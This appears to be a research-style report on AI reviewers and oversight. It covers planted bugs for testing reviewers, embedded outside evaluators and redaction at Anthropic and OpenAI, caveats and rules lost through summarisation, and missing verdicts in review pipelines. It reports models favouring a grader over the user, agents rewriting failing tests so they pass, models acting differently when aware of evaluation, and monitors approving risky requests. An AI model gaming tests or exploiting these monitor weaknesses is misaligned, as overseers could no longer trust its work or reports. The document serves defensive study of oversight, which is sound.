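A generator can also adapt to its reviewer during training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a grader scores the results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI which found that models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over the user's instructions as this training goes on. Factories in Gujarat responded to stricter auditors by polluting less. A generator trained on a reviewer's verdicts might similarly write better code,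 or it might only learn to produce what that reviewer approves.

### Testing the reviewer with planted errors

A back-check repeats a review and compares the results. Another way to test a reviewer is to put a known mistake into the work and see whether the reviewer reports it. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2012 theoretical paper by Rahman, which recommends that the employer secretly change something at random and check whether the inspector notices. In a factory, that would mean secretly adding pollution, so back-checks were the practical substitute. In software it is easy, because the orchestrator can add a bug to a copy of a patch, send the copy to the reviewer and delete it afterwards.

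Researchers already use planted errors to measure AI reviewers, as in Song's experiments and the outside tests of Anthropic's command classifier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitors, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The two organisations have provisionally agreed to another such assessment. These tests measure how good a reviewer is at one moment, but it still seems to be unknown whether a pipeline lets through fewer bugs when its operators keep planting errors.

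The human evidence applies poorly to AI reviewers. Gujarat's auditors probably took more care because they knew that somebody might repeat their readings, but planning to test a model later doesn't improve its reviews now. So planted errors can help only if somebody acts on the results, for example by replacing the reviewer, changing its pass mark or adding an automatic test for the kind of bug it misses.

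A useful test also needs many planted bugs. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50, its estimated catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. Planting five bugs a week would give little information about the reviewer's performance in any single week, but a team could combine several months of results if the reviewer and its instructions stayed the same.

The planted bugs must also resemble the generator's own, or the test won't measure how well the reviewer catches those. The reviewer shouldn't be able to recognise the planted bugs as a test. Apollo Research reports that, in its work with OpenAI, models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected how they behaved. Planted bugs should therefore arrive through the ordinary queue, among real patches. Whoever writes the reviewer's instructions should not know what the bugs are, because the instructions might then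 list them.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

People also audit AI companies, and in 2026 some have worked in the companies' offices. The two best-known arrangements are METR's at Anthropic and a set of pilots at OpenAI.

Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It also announced that METR staff would get access like that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

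OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Each assessor has its own terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, so it is the easiest to compare with METR.

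| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | A handful of models, plus selected tests and records |
| Payment | None for its first assessment, but free use of Anthropic's models | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them within predefined categories | OpenAI can request them for any non-public information |
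| Can it disclose that redactions mattered? | Yes | Yes |
| Results on unreleased models | Included in its first report | Not publishable |

OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides on requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

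Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. The terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way, though Apollo can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm it. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", and she criticised the assessors' lack of access to internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

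Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire's work may be valuable to OpenAI, but it is weak evidence for people outside the company.

Another problem arises when the company under review pays the reviewer. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. The Gujarat reform included such a pool as one of its four parts. METR avoids the fee, and *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that METR used Anthropic's free tokens (units of text that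 a model processes) mostly to analyse data. But METR could still lose its access, because it needs Anthropic's permission to be there.

### What the first redacted report shows

METR's first assessment under this kind of access came out in November. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

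According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to say that material had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

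METR describes Anthropic's right as covering any non-public information in the report, which seems broader than the predefined categories in the October announcement. The work began in August, so it may have been done under earlier terms, or the categories may be broad enough that the difference has little effect.

The evaluators went beyond what the company had said. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the review also revealed a more precise estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company's public report in August described the speed-up as significant but less than double. The private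 version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

That is a benefit, since nobody outside Anthropic could have compared the two versions. But this was an easy case, because both sides agreed that the risk was low. A finding that should stop Anthropic from releasing a model would be a harder test of independence.

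### The arguments over redaction

The main argument for redaction is that companies would not give evaluators deep access without it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report. Anthropic also says that some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. An assessment of how AI speeds up AI research could also make the danger worse if it taught rival companies how to go faster.

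Some past redactions seem to have been harmless. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, it read the full version and judged five redactions individually. It concluded that disclosure would have had some downside for Anthropic without helping the public much. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, listed what was missing: details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of it had affected METR's conclusions or tone.

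In the November report, by contrast, the redactions removed most of the best evidence. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. This makes the loss worse, because other experts who might have interpreted the data differently can't see it.

Rules about unreleased models can hide just as much. Mowshowitz points out that one can still argue from public models alone that Anthropic's progress has not sped up in a lasting way, but that this argument fails once METR's data on internal models is included. Under terms like Transluce's, an evaluator could have found the same thing and been unable to publish it.

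Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects more broadly that METR has few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that, by METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from the audit. The essay appeared before METR's November reports, and METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence against the strongest version of this criticism. But the point about authority still stands, because Anthropic can carry on regardless of any objection METR publishes.

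A company's right to withdraw from a review can matter as much as its right to edit it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four companies. Each could approve what non-public information appeared, and each could withdraw partway through. METR noted redactions only where they were highly relevant to its conclusions. An evaluator who knows that a company can withdraw may soften a draft to keep it involved, even without a threat. The newer right to disclose redactions is an improvement because a company can no longer cut important evidence without readers being told.

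A better compromise would be to send the full report to somebody who can act on it. Transluce will give an unredacted copy to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of OpenAI's management but not of the organisation. Mowshowitz supports a subpoena so that Congress can see METR's full report. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. None of the published terms provides for a back-check like Gujarat's, in which a second evaluator, chosen by somebody other than the company, would repeat a random part of the first one's analysis using the same confidential data.

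## What is lost when the work is summarised for the reviewer?

AI reviewers often judge work from a shortened record, because the software around them cuts it down first. In one study, when part of the record was hidden, reviewers failed to judge correctly in a fifth to a third of the cases they had got right with the full record. A summary can also make an unchecked claim look settled, and some models then approve most of the risky actions they had refused before.

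### Why the reviewer gets a shortened record

An agent's record contains every command it ran, every result it got and everything it wrote. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that a single run on some long tasks produces several hundred thousand tokens, more than many models can read at once. When the context fills to a set point, typically 90–95% of the limit, the software has a model summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. A reviewer that joins later may get only the summary.

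Records also lose detail when an agent delegates part of a task to a subagent, which usually reports its result but not how it got there. Software may show several steps as one action, such as "updated the tests". *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a handoff usually has room for only one answer or plan, so any doubt about it is left out.

Suppose the agent fixing the timestamps runs the tests, sees three fail, rewrites those three to accept the new format and runs everything again. The summary "Updated the tests; all pass" would be true, but it would leave out the fact the reviewer most needs to know, which is that the three tests failed before the agent rewrote them.

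### The same work with some steps hidden

In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) measured how much hiding steps from a reviewer affects its judgment. They took about 2,200 cases from four collections of finished agent runs whose correct verdicts were known. Some cases asked whether the agent had done a step correctly, some whether it had behaved safely, and some which of two runs was better. Seven models judged each case from the full record, from a record with some steps hidden, and from one with the hidden steps put back. The agents were not rerun, so the work being judged stayed the same.

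The researchers hid steps from the reviewer in three ways: they merged several steps into one action, hid a stretch of work behind a handoff to another agent, or cut the early history. Of the verdicts that had been correct with the full record, 31.0% were no longer correct when the researchers merged steps, 30.9% when they hid delegated work and 20.3% when they cut the history. Restoring the steps corrected 85.5% of these failed verdicts but made 5.2% of the others incorrect.

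A "failure" here means either a wrong verdict or no verdict, and the mix of the two depended on the review method. The first two columns below are for merged steps. The last column covers all three ways of hiding steps and gives the share of bad runs that reviewers rejected when they saw the full record but passed when they saw the shortened one.

| Review method | Wrong verdict | No verdict | Bad runs passed |
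|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: give a verdict | 15.8% | 0.7% | 41.3% |
| Evidence-demanding: first decide whether the evidence is sufficient | 10.6% | 24.0% | 29.4% |
| Record on request: may ask for the hidden steps | 17.5% | 7.5% | 26.2% |
| Second audit: re-examine the evidence-demanding verdict | 9.4% | 39.9% | 24.8% |

The instructions explain much of this pattern. The evidence-demanding prompt included an instruction to abstain if the reviewer couldn't see enough to decide. The direct prompt had no instruction to consider whether the evidence was sufficient, so the reviewer guessed. Across the four methods, 13.4% of the verdicts became wrong when steps were merged, and 17.7% disappeared. The combined 31% is less alarming than it looks, because abstaining is often the right response to a missing record.

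The direct reviewers' guesses leaned towards approval. They passed 41.3% of the bad runs they had previously rejected, but rejected only 6.6% of the good runs they had previously passed. This is probably because a bad run often looks bad at only one or two steps, and looks normal when those are hidden. A direct reviewer that flags 90% of bad runs from the full record would flag only about 53% from a shortened one (ignoring any it catches only when steps are hidden). This would cut s in the first section's formula by about two fifths, even though the reviewer is unchanged.

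Reconsidering the verdicts did not make up for the missing evidence. The second audit fixed 8.7% of the first verdicts that were wrong or missing, but it undid 28.5% of the correct ones.

Some of the failures were noise. In a follow-up with two of the models and two of the collections, asking again with the same shortened record recovered 22–33% of failed verdicts. Restoring the names of the tools the agent had used, but not its exact commands or their results, recovered 34–54%, and restoring everything recovered 74–83%. So asking again would have recovered some of the 85.5%, but more than half of the recovery in this follow-up needed the hidden steps.

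The study is weaker evidence about real summaries, because Sheshanarayana and Goli left a marker wherever they hid steps. The reviewer therefore knew something was missing. A written summary can supply useful facts that a marker doesn't, but it can also hide the omission so well that the reviewer doesn't think to ask about it.

### When "unverified" disappears

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tested summaries that mislead in this way. The reviewer reads a request, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard, and a note about whether anyone has authorised it. In one version, the note reads "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized". In another, it reads only "this action is authorized". Hu wrote 40 risky requests that a reviewer should refuse unless somebody has verified the authorisation, and 16 safe ones that a reviewer should approve even without verification.

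Removing the warning raised approval of the risky requests from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B, two small open models. Approval also rose for two models that Hu used through their makers' services, from 6% to 98.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 48% to 99.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

Summaries were less of a concern for the other seven of the eleven models, but only because most of them ignored the warning in the first place. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of the risky requests when the note didn't mention authorisation, and 99% when it mentioned an authorisation marked as unverified. A perfect summary would not help a reviewer that gives the word "authorized" more weight than the warning beside it.

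Hu then checked how often ordinary handoffs lose the warning. Five models summarised notes, and two stronger models judged the results. The summaries lost the warning entirely in 10–13% of cases, nearly all of them written by the smallest model. Memory compressors, which shorten a note for storage, lost it in 36% to 90% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B lost it most often, although it had kept the warning in all 12 of its summaries. A model that keeps the warning when summarising can therefore lose it when compressing, so a team has to test each step with the prompt it uses.

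The contractor's request shows how the meaning changes. Hu's samples of damaged notes come from several requests, so the second and third rows use wording adapted to the contractor's request.

| Stage | Text of the note |
|---|---|
| The planner writes | Give the contractor read access to the analytics dashboard. (UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized. |
| The summariser writes | Giving the contractor access to the analytics dashboard is authorized and within policy. Verification not available. |
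| The memory compressor writes | Give the contractor dashboard access, as per authorization. |

The summariser keeps the caveat but moves it to the end, where it could mean either that nobody has checked or that the paperwork is somewhere else. The compressor then drops the caveat. The reviewer sees only the last line, which reads as if someone with the authority to approve the request had approved it.

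With the original note, none of the three reviewing models approved more than 5% of the risky requests. When Hu ran the whole chain with a small summariser and a small compressor, they approved 57%, 67% and 81%. A better summariser helped only a little. In a separate comparison, it kept the wording of the warning in 98% of cases instead of 59%, but the two reviewers tested still approved 43% and 48% of the risky requests. The summary often put the authorisation first and the caveat last, so the warning had little effect even when its wording was kept.

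The warning also made reviewers refuse safe requests, such as adding a new employee to the team's calendar. It lowered Llama's approval of these from 70% to 40%, and Qwen2.5-14B refused all 16. On average, the three reviewers at the end of the chain approved 3% of risky requests and 32% of safe ones when the warning was visible. After the chain had shortened the notes, they approved 68% of risky requests and 100% of safe ones. The gap between safe and risky was about 30 points in both cases, so the summaries made these reviewers much more lenient but hardly changed how well they could tell a safe request from a risky one. A team might still prefer the stricter reviews, since a needless refusal usually does less harm than giving the wrong person access.

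### Do stronger models avoid the problem?

The open models Hu tested have at most 14 billion parameters in the main test, and most date from 2024. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the strongest current models. Related studies of newer models suggest that better models are less easily misled by a doubtful claim when the doubt is stated, but that summaries still leave the doubt out.

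In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two commercial memory products that turn conversations into stored facts. Kwon gave them a casual remark that Alice had become an administrator, and both products stored it as a plain fact every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 then granted requests that this false status would have authorised. When Kwon instead told the models directly that Alice was "probably" an administrator, neither granted anything it shouldn't have. A control that stored the original wording never turned the remark into a fact.

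The doubt had to be explicit, though. When the wording was "a user states" that Alice is an administrator, Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the claim like a verified fact, but recording who made a claim does not show that anyone checked it. The experiment used only a few dozen artificial requests and memories, so the exact rates mean little outside it.

A reviewer's own objection can weaken in the same way before it reaches the agent that acts. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer noticed in every case that an action lacked a required approval. Other models then wrote handoffs for the agent that would act. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of the handoffs no longer presented the missing approval as a reason to stop. In one, the approval was described as a formality that somebody could complete later. This weakening lowers d, the first section's term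 for the share of flags that arrive intact.

The results differed greatly between models. Across all the kinds of handoff, objections lost their force in about 65–70% of cases with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 3% with GPT-5.4 and 18% when it reasoned first. GPT-5.4 was tested on fewer cases, so the comparison is rough. The experiment also used prompts designed to put pressure on the objection, for example by putting a deadline before it, and the acting agent was told to treat anything less than an explicit stop as advice. The 97.2% therefore shows how badly a handoff can go wrong, and ordinary handoffs may do much better.

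Summaries lose rules as well as objections, and a reviewer can't enforce a rule it never sees. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. Although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints, Claude Opus 4.6's summaries left out an average of 0.51 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex's left out 2.73. The losses grew as agents summarised their earlier summaries, from about one missing rule after the first summary to about two after the tenth.

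The same researchers found that in 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of the user's instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A reviewer of the timestamp patch would probably learn that the user wanted the timezone fixed, but might not learn that the user had said not to touch the billing code. An agent can recover what it was building by rereading its own files, but an instruction to leave something alone may exist only in the conversation.

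Chen (2026) found in *Governance Decay* that the model writing the summary mattered more than the model acting on it. Across seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, agents never broke a rule they could see, but broke it in 30% of cases after their context was compacted into a summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7% of the time when working from its own summaries and 53% when working from DeepSeek's. An organisation that pays for the best reviewer but uses a cheaper summariser may therefore get little benefit from the better reviewer.

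### Letting the reviewer see the original record

The simplest remedy is to keep the original record and let the reviewer fetch the parts it needs, but in Sheshanarayana and Goli's experiment, reviewers that could request the hidden steps did so in only 37.4% of cases. When steps were merged, these reviewers failed in 25.0% of cases, compared with 16.4% for direct review. The prompt limited requests to cases where the record was necessary, and a reviewer that has found no sign of a problem won't judge the record necessary.

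With merged steps and the right to request them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, the newest model, failed in 3% to 11% of cases, depending on the collection. GPT-OSS-120B, an older open model, failed in 56% on one of those collections. A strong reviewer can probably decide what to look up, but a weaker one should automatically get the important parts, such as the full test log and every change to a test file.

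Saving the record is not enough by itself. When Salle and colleagues let agents look up their full history in a file after compaction, the agents' scores did not improve. However, those agents could already recover most of what they needed from their own work, and the scores did not measure whether the file helped them remember the rules.

The record can leave out the generator's explanations, so it is compatible with deliberately withholding the generator's reasoning from the reviewer. The surrounding software, not the generator, should save the record as the work happens.

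### Attaching the status to the claim

Hu recommends storing the verification status as a separate field attached to the claim, so that the reviewer doesn't depend on how a summariser words it. But the field has to bypass the summariser, because summarisers don't preserve it reliably. When Hu passed the status through two summarisers as a JSON field, Qwen2.5-7B kept it in more than 80% of cases, compared with about a quarter when it was in ordinary prose. Llama-3.1-8B kept it in 10% of cases as a field and in all cases as prose.

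Ordinary program code should therefore keep the verification status field out of the summariser and attach it to the summary afterwards. Nobody seems to have tested this in a full review pipeline, but the same method works for rules. When Chen's software reinserted the rule after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens, violations fell from 30% to zero. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), summaries kept 17% of users' constraints on average, while a separate list kept over 90%.

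Where the status appears matters too. When Hu added an "unverified" tag to the end of notes that had lost theirs, approval of risky requests fell by only 15 to 27 points and stayed far above the original level. Sun and colleagues restored the whole objection, including what was missing, who could approve it and what to do meanwhile, and the acting agents' forbidden actions fell from 85.2% of cases to zero. In a related test, restoring only the stop label also reduced forbidden actions to zero, while restoring only the missing requirement left them at 73%.

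A status can also go out of date. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that remembers a software library passing its checks. If somebody later revokes a security key that the library depends on, the memory still accurately records the old check, but the library no longer passes. Agents with ordinary memories published 62% of the items that had failed in this indirect way. The researchers then recorded what each verdict depended on and had program code withdraw the verdict when any of those things failed. This reduced the figure to 0.3%, with 37% fewer checks than verifying everything each time. When users mentioned the dependencies in a different conversation from the verdict, the system missed more of them and the figure rose to between 9% and 22%.

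Labelling claims only as "verified" or "unverified" may not be enough. *EA-Graph* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, adds "unprovable" for a claim that the agent can no longer check because the evidence has changed and is out of its reach. The distinction is useful because more work can settle an unverified claim, while an unprovable one needs a person or a new source of evidence.

None of this helps if the generator can fill in the status field itself, as with the customer-consent record in the first section. Kwon's agents acted on a false claim with a forged reference to an official system as readily as they acted on any other confident statement. A claim without a status should count as unverified.

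### Telling the reviewer to be suspicious

An instruction to distrust unverified claims takes only one sentence to add, but its effect varied between models. Hu told reviewers that an authorisation counts only if somebody has verified it. With this instruction, removing the warning no longer increased the number of risky requests that Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B approved. Qwen2.5-1.5B became more sensitive to the missing warning, and Llama-3.1-8B refused many safe requests even when their authorisation was marked as verified.

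The instruction worked better in Sun and colleagues' experiment, where telling agents to check for authorisation reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. Many of those handoffs still mentioned the missing approval, so the agents could notice it. But the instruction did not repair the handoffs, and a later agent that read one without being told to check could still act without authorisation.

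Kwon found that a strong instruction to distrust memory stopped all five models from granting false requests, but only because they passed every request to a human, including those where the memory was right. When Kwon gave three of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, a staff directory to compare with the memory, they made the right decision every time and passed nothing to a human. Real directories contain errors, unlike the one in the experiment, but a reviewer with a second source can at least notice when it disagrees with the memory.

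## What should happen when a verdict is cut off or never arrives?

The orchestrator should record a missing verdict as missing, not as a pass or a rejection, and note the reason. It should then retry the review and bring in a person if the retry fails. Many systems instead record a pass or a rejection by default. In one AI system that searched for proofs, approval was impossible in ten of twelve reviews, and nothing alerted the people running the system.

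### From text to a decision

A reviewing model writes text until it finishes or reaches a length limit, which often covers hidden reasoning as well as the answer. A program called a parser then searches the text for the verdict and puts it in a field, such as "approved = true". The orchestrator combines that field with any other verdicts and acts on the result.

Suppose the reviewer of the timestamp patch is meant to end its report with "Verdict: fail". If a long discussion of date formats uses up the length limit, the report stops before that line, and the parser finds no verdict even if the reviewer found the bug.

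Text can also be unreadable for other reasons. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), models judged code comments and had to answer in JSON, a common format for structured data. Some wrote broken JSON, some repeated themselves until they hit the limit, and some refused in a way that broke the format. Others returned valid but empty JSON, which a program that checks only the format would accept. One Qwen3 model's output was almost always readable, but the model often failed when it had to reason step by step in Greek. A team should therefore test its reviewer with the language and prompt it will use.

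Checking programs have similar problems. On one coding task in *VerifierBench*, a checker written by the model Kimi K3 judged nine of 15 solutions correctly and ran out of time on the other six. On a retail task, a checker written by GPT-5.6-sol failed all nine correct attempts because it expected structured data and got a plain user ID. It never checked the customer's order, but it returned the same "fail" that a wrong order would have produced.

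A parsing error can reverse a verdict. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade a small model's answers to trivia questions. Their first run produced 190 verdicts of CORRECT, ten of RETRACTED and none of INCORRECT. The parser searched for "CORRECT" first, and "INCORRECT" contains those letters, so it recorded every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT. The researchers noticed the error because a model that small could not have got everything right, and they had read some of its wrong answers.

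*SLMJury* (2026) avoids that mistake, but its parser is more permissive. It tries six patterns in turn, starting with a verdict in a box and ending with the last "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text. The last pattern could produce a verdict that was never given. For example, if the text broke off after "next, I will check whether this is correct", the parser would record a pass. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) never infers a verdict from free text, and it treats missing, ambiguous and conflicting verdicts as invalid. This loses a few real verdicts, but a retry can recover them, and nobody would look for a false verdict once it had been recorded.

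### A panel that could not approve anything

*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system built to work on an open problem about error-correcting codes. Alice and Bob exchange bits so that Bob can learn Alice's message, while an adversary erases some of the bits. The problem is to find what fraction of the bits the adversary can erase before every possible code fails. Mathematicians had shown that the answer lies between 3/5 and 2/3. Most of the relevant mathematics isn't available in a form that a proof checker can read, so models had to judge the proofs.

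One model, the prover, wrote attempts. When it presented an attempt as complete, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed it, and all three had to approve. If a reviewer crashed, ran out of turns or returned something unreadable, the software stored "approved = false". The researchers ran the system three times, with a different prover each time. The runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694 in total. Of the 37 attempts, 12 reached the reviewers.

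None of the 12 attempts won approval, as one would expect with a hard open problem, but ten of the 36 reviews contained no judgement. All ten came from Claude. Eight had no readable output, and two were errors from the service running the model. Each belonged to a different attempt, so ten of the 12 attempts could not have won approval however good the proof was. The runs finished normally, and the records looked just like unanimous rejections.

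The missing verdicts changed none of the 12 outcomes, because the GPT reviewer gave a real judgement every time and never approved a proof. If the prover had found a correct proof, the fault would probably have made the system reject it and keep searching. Xu and colleagues have not established the cause, but they suspect that the software could not parse Claude's answers when Claude reasoned at length. Claude did not seem to have reached its length limit.

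In three cases, the Gemini reviewer approved an attempt that the GPT reviewer rejected. All three attempts gave 2/3 as the answer, and Gemini's review of one included the words "mathematically rigorous, complete". With Gemini as its only reviewer, the system would have announced a solution three times. The researchers credit the use of different models for preventing this, but they can't rule out that a second review by the same model would have helped as much. Gemini may also have been more likely to approve its own work. It was the prover for 10 of the 12 attempts, so it must have written at least one of the three it approved. No expert has checked the disputed proofs.

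The rejections caused another problem. The system kept a library of lemmas, small proved results that later attempts could reuse, and it took them from reviews as well as proofs. Of the 93 lemmas it added, 24 came from reviews of rejected attempts. In one of these, a reviewer corrected the arithmetic in a failed proof by writing that balancing two quantities gives "p = 4/9, not 5/8", but in the library the correction looks like an established fact about the problem.

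The lemma extractor kept only what a text both stated and proved. This worked well on proofs, where it took an average of 0.25 lemmas from each of eight attempts that a test prompt had told the prover to invent, compared with 3.82 from each genuine attempt. But a reviewer may state something that holds only under an assumption in the argument it is refuting. The extractor kept the statement and dropped the refutation, much as the summaries in the previous section dropped the word "unverified".

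These lemmas reached later provers. Of the 1,469 answers the library gave, 174 (11.8%) cited at least one of them. Nearly all of those answers went to the run with GPT as the prover. None of that run's own attempts had reached the reviewers, but it shared a library with the other two runs. Nobody tested whether this did any harm, and the other 69 lemmas also came from unapproved attempts. The easiest remedy is to stop taking lemmas from reviews. Another is to label each lemma with the argument it helped to refute, so later provers can see where it came from.

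### How often verdicts go missing

Ten of the 36 reviews (28%) were missing, but the sample is small and one faulty connection could explain all ten. In larger studies, the share of missing reviews ranges from almost none to more than half.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, repeatedly asked two models which of two answers was better. About 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were unreadable, compared with almost none of Claude Haiku 4.5's. The verdict came at the end of each response, so any response that ran past 4,096 tokens was cut off before giving one. Ayyagari thinks Gemini was repeating itself until it hit the limit, probably because the study had given it an unusually small allowance for reasoning. The 24% figure is therefore weak evidence about Gemini under normal settings, but it does show that one setting can make many verdicts unreadable.

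The remedy was to enforce an output format with a field for an explanation followed by a field for the verdict, so the models could still reason before deciding. At each step, the software let the model choose only tokens that fit this format. Claude models had to submit the same two fields through a tool. After this change, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge on every set of questions.

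Even with an enforced format, a model can give the wrong verdict or keep filling the explanation field until it reaches the limit. Ayyagari also cites evidence that format restrictions can change how models reason. The permitted verdicts should include "cannot tell", because a reviewer limited to "pass" and "fail" has to guess when it is unsure.

Verdicts went missing more often when agents had to write the checking program themselves. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the same model in eight harnesses, the software that runs a model as an agent, and tested the resulting checkers on 189 attempts at command-line tasks. When they gave a verdict, the checkers from a harness called pi agreed best with the official results, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. But they gave no verdict on 67 of the attempts (35%), and counting those as errors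 cut the score to 0.05. The researchers' own harness, also called Veritas, left only seven attempts without a verdict and scored 0.47.

Counting every missing verdict as an error is harsh, because a missing verdict on a bad attempt does no harm if the pipeline blocks the attempt. Veritas also had a serious weakness, since its checkers accepted only 45% of the known correct solutions. But a team that looked only at the delivered verdicts would have chosen pi and had no check on a third of its work.

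### Pass, reject or ask again

Of the 1,000 patches in the first section, 100 are bad. Suppose a reviewer flags 90% of the bad patches it judges, but 24% of its verdicts go missing at random. If the system fails open and passes the unjudged patches, about 32 bad ones get through instead of ten. If it fails closed and rejects them, only about eight bad ones get through, but it also blocks 216 of the 900 good patches.

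Missing verdicts are unlikely to be random. Long, complicated patches are more likely to reach the reviewer's limit, and they may also contain more bugs. A system that approves patches without a complete verdict would then approve the ones that most need review.

Failing closed makes sense when a mistake would be hard to undo. According to finisky's *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, the classifier that checks Claude Code's commands blocks a command whenever the classifier's response is unreadable, late or an error. The user can still approve the command by hand, so a fault in the classifier delays the work but doesn't stop it. The proof-search system had no similar way to proceed without a verdict.

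With several reviewers, the effect of a missing verdict depends on the voting rule. The table shows what happens when one of three reviewers returns nothing. Under majority voting, the work needs two passing verdicts.

| The other two verdicts | Rule | Silence counts as a fail | Silence counts as a pass | System records an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | Unanimity | Rejected | Accepted | Undecided |
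| Both pass | Majority | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| One pass, one fail | Unanimity | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| One pass, one fail | Majority | Rejected | Accepted | Undecided |
| Both fail | Either | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

The missing verdict matters only in the two undecided cases, so the orchestrator needs to ask again only in those cases. It should still log every missing verdict, because a reviewer that has stopped working will cause problems later.

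In the proof-search study, Claude returned a judgement on only two attempts, so it must have given none on at least one of the three that Gemini approved and GPT rejected. If the system had used majority voting and counted a missing judgement as approval, it would have announced a solution that only Gemini had approved.

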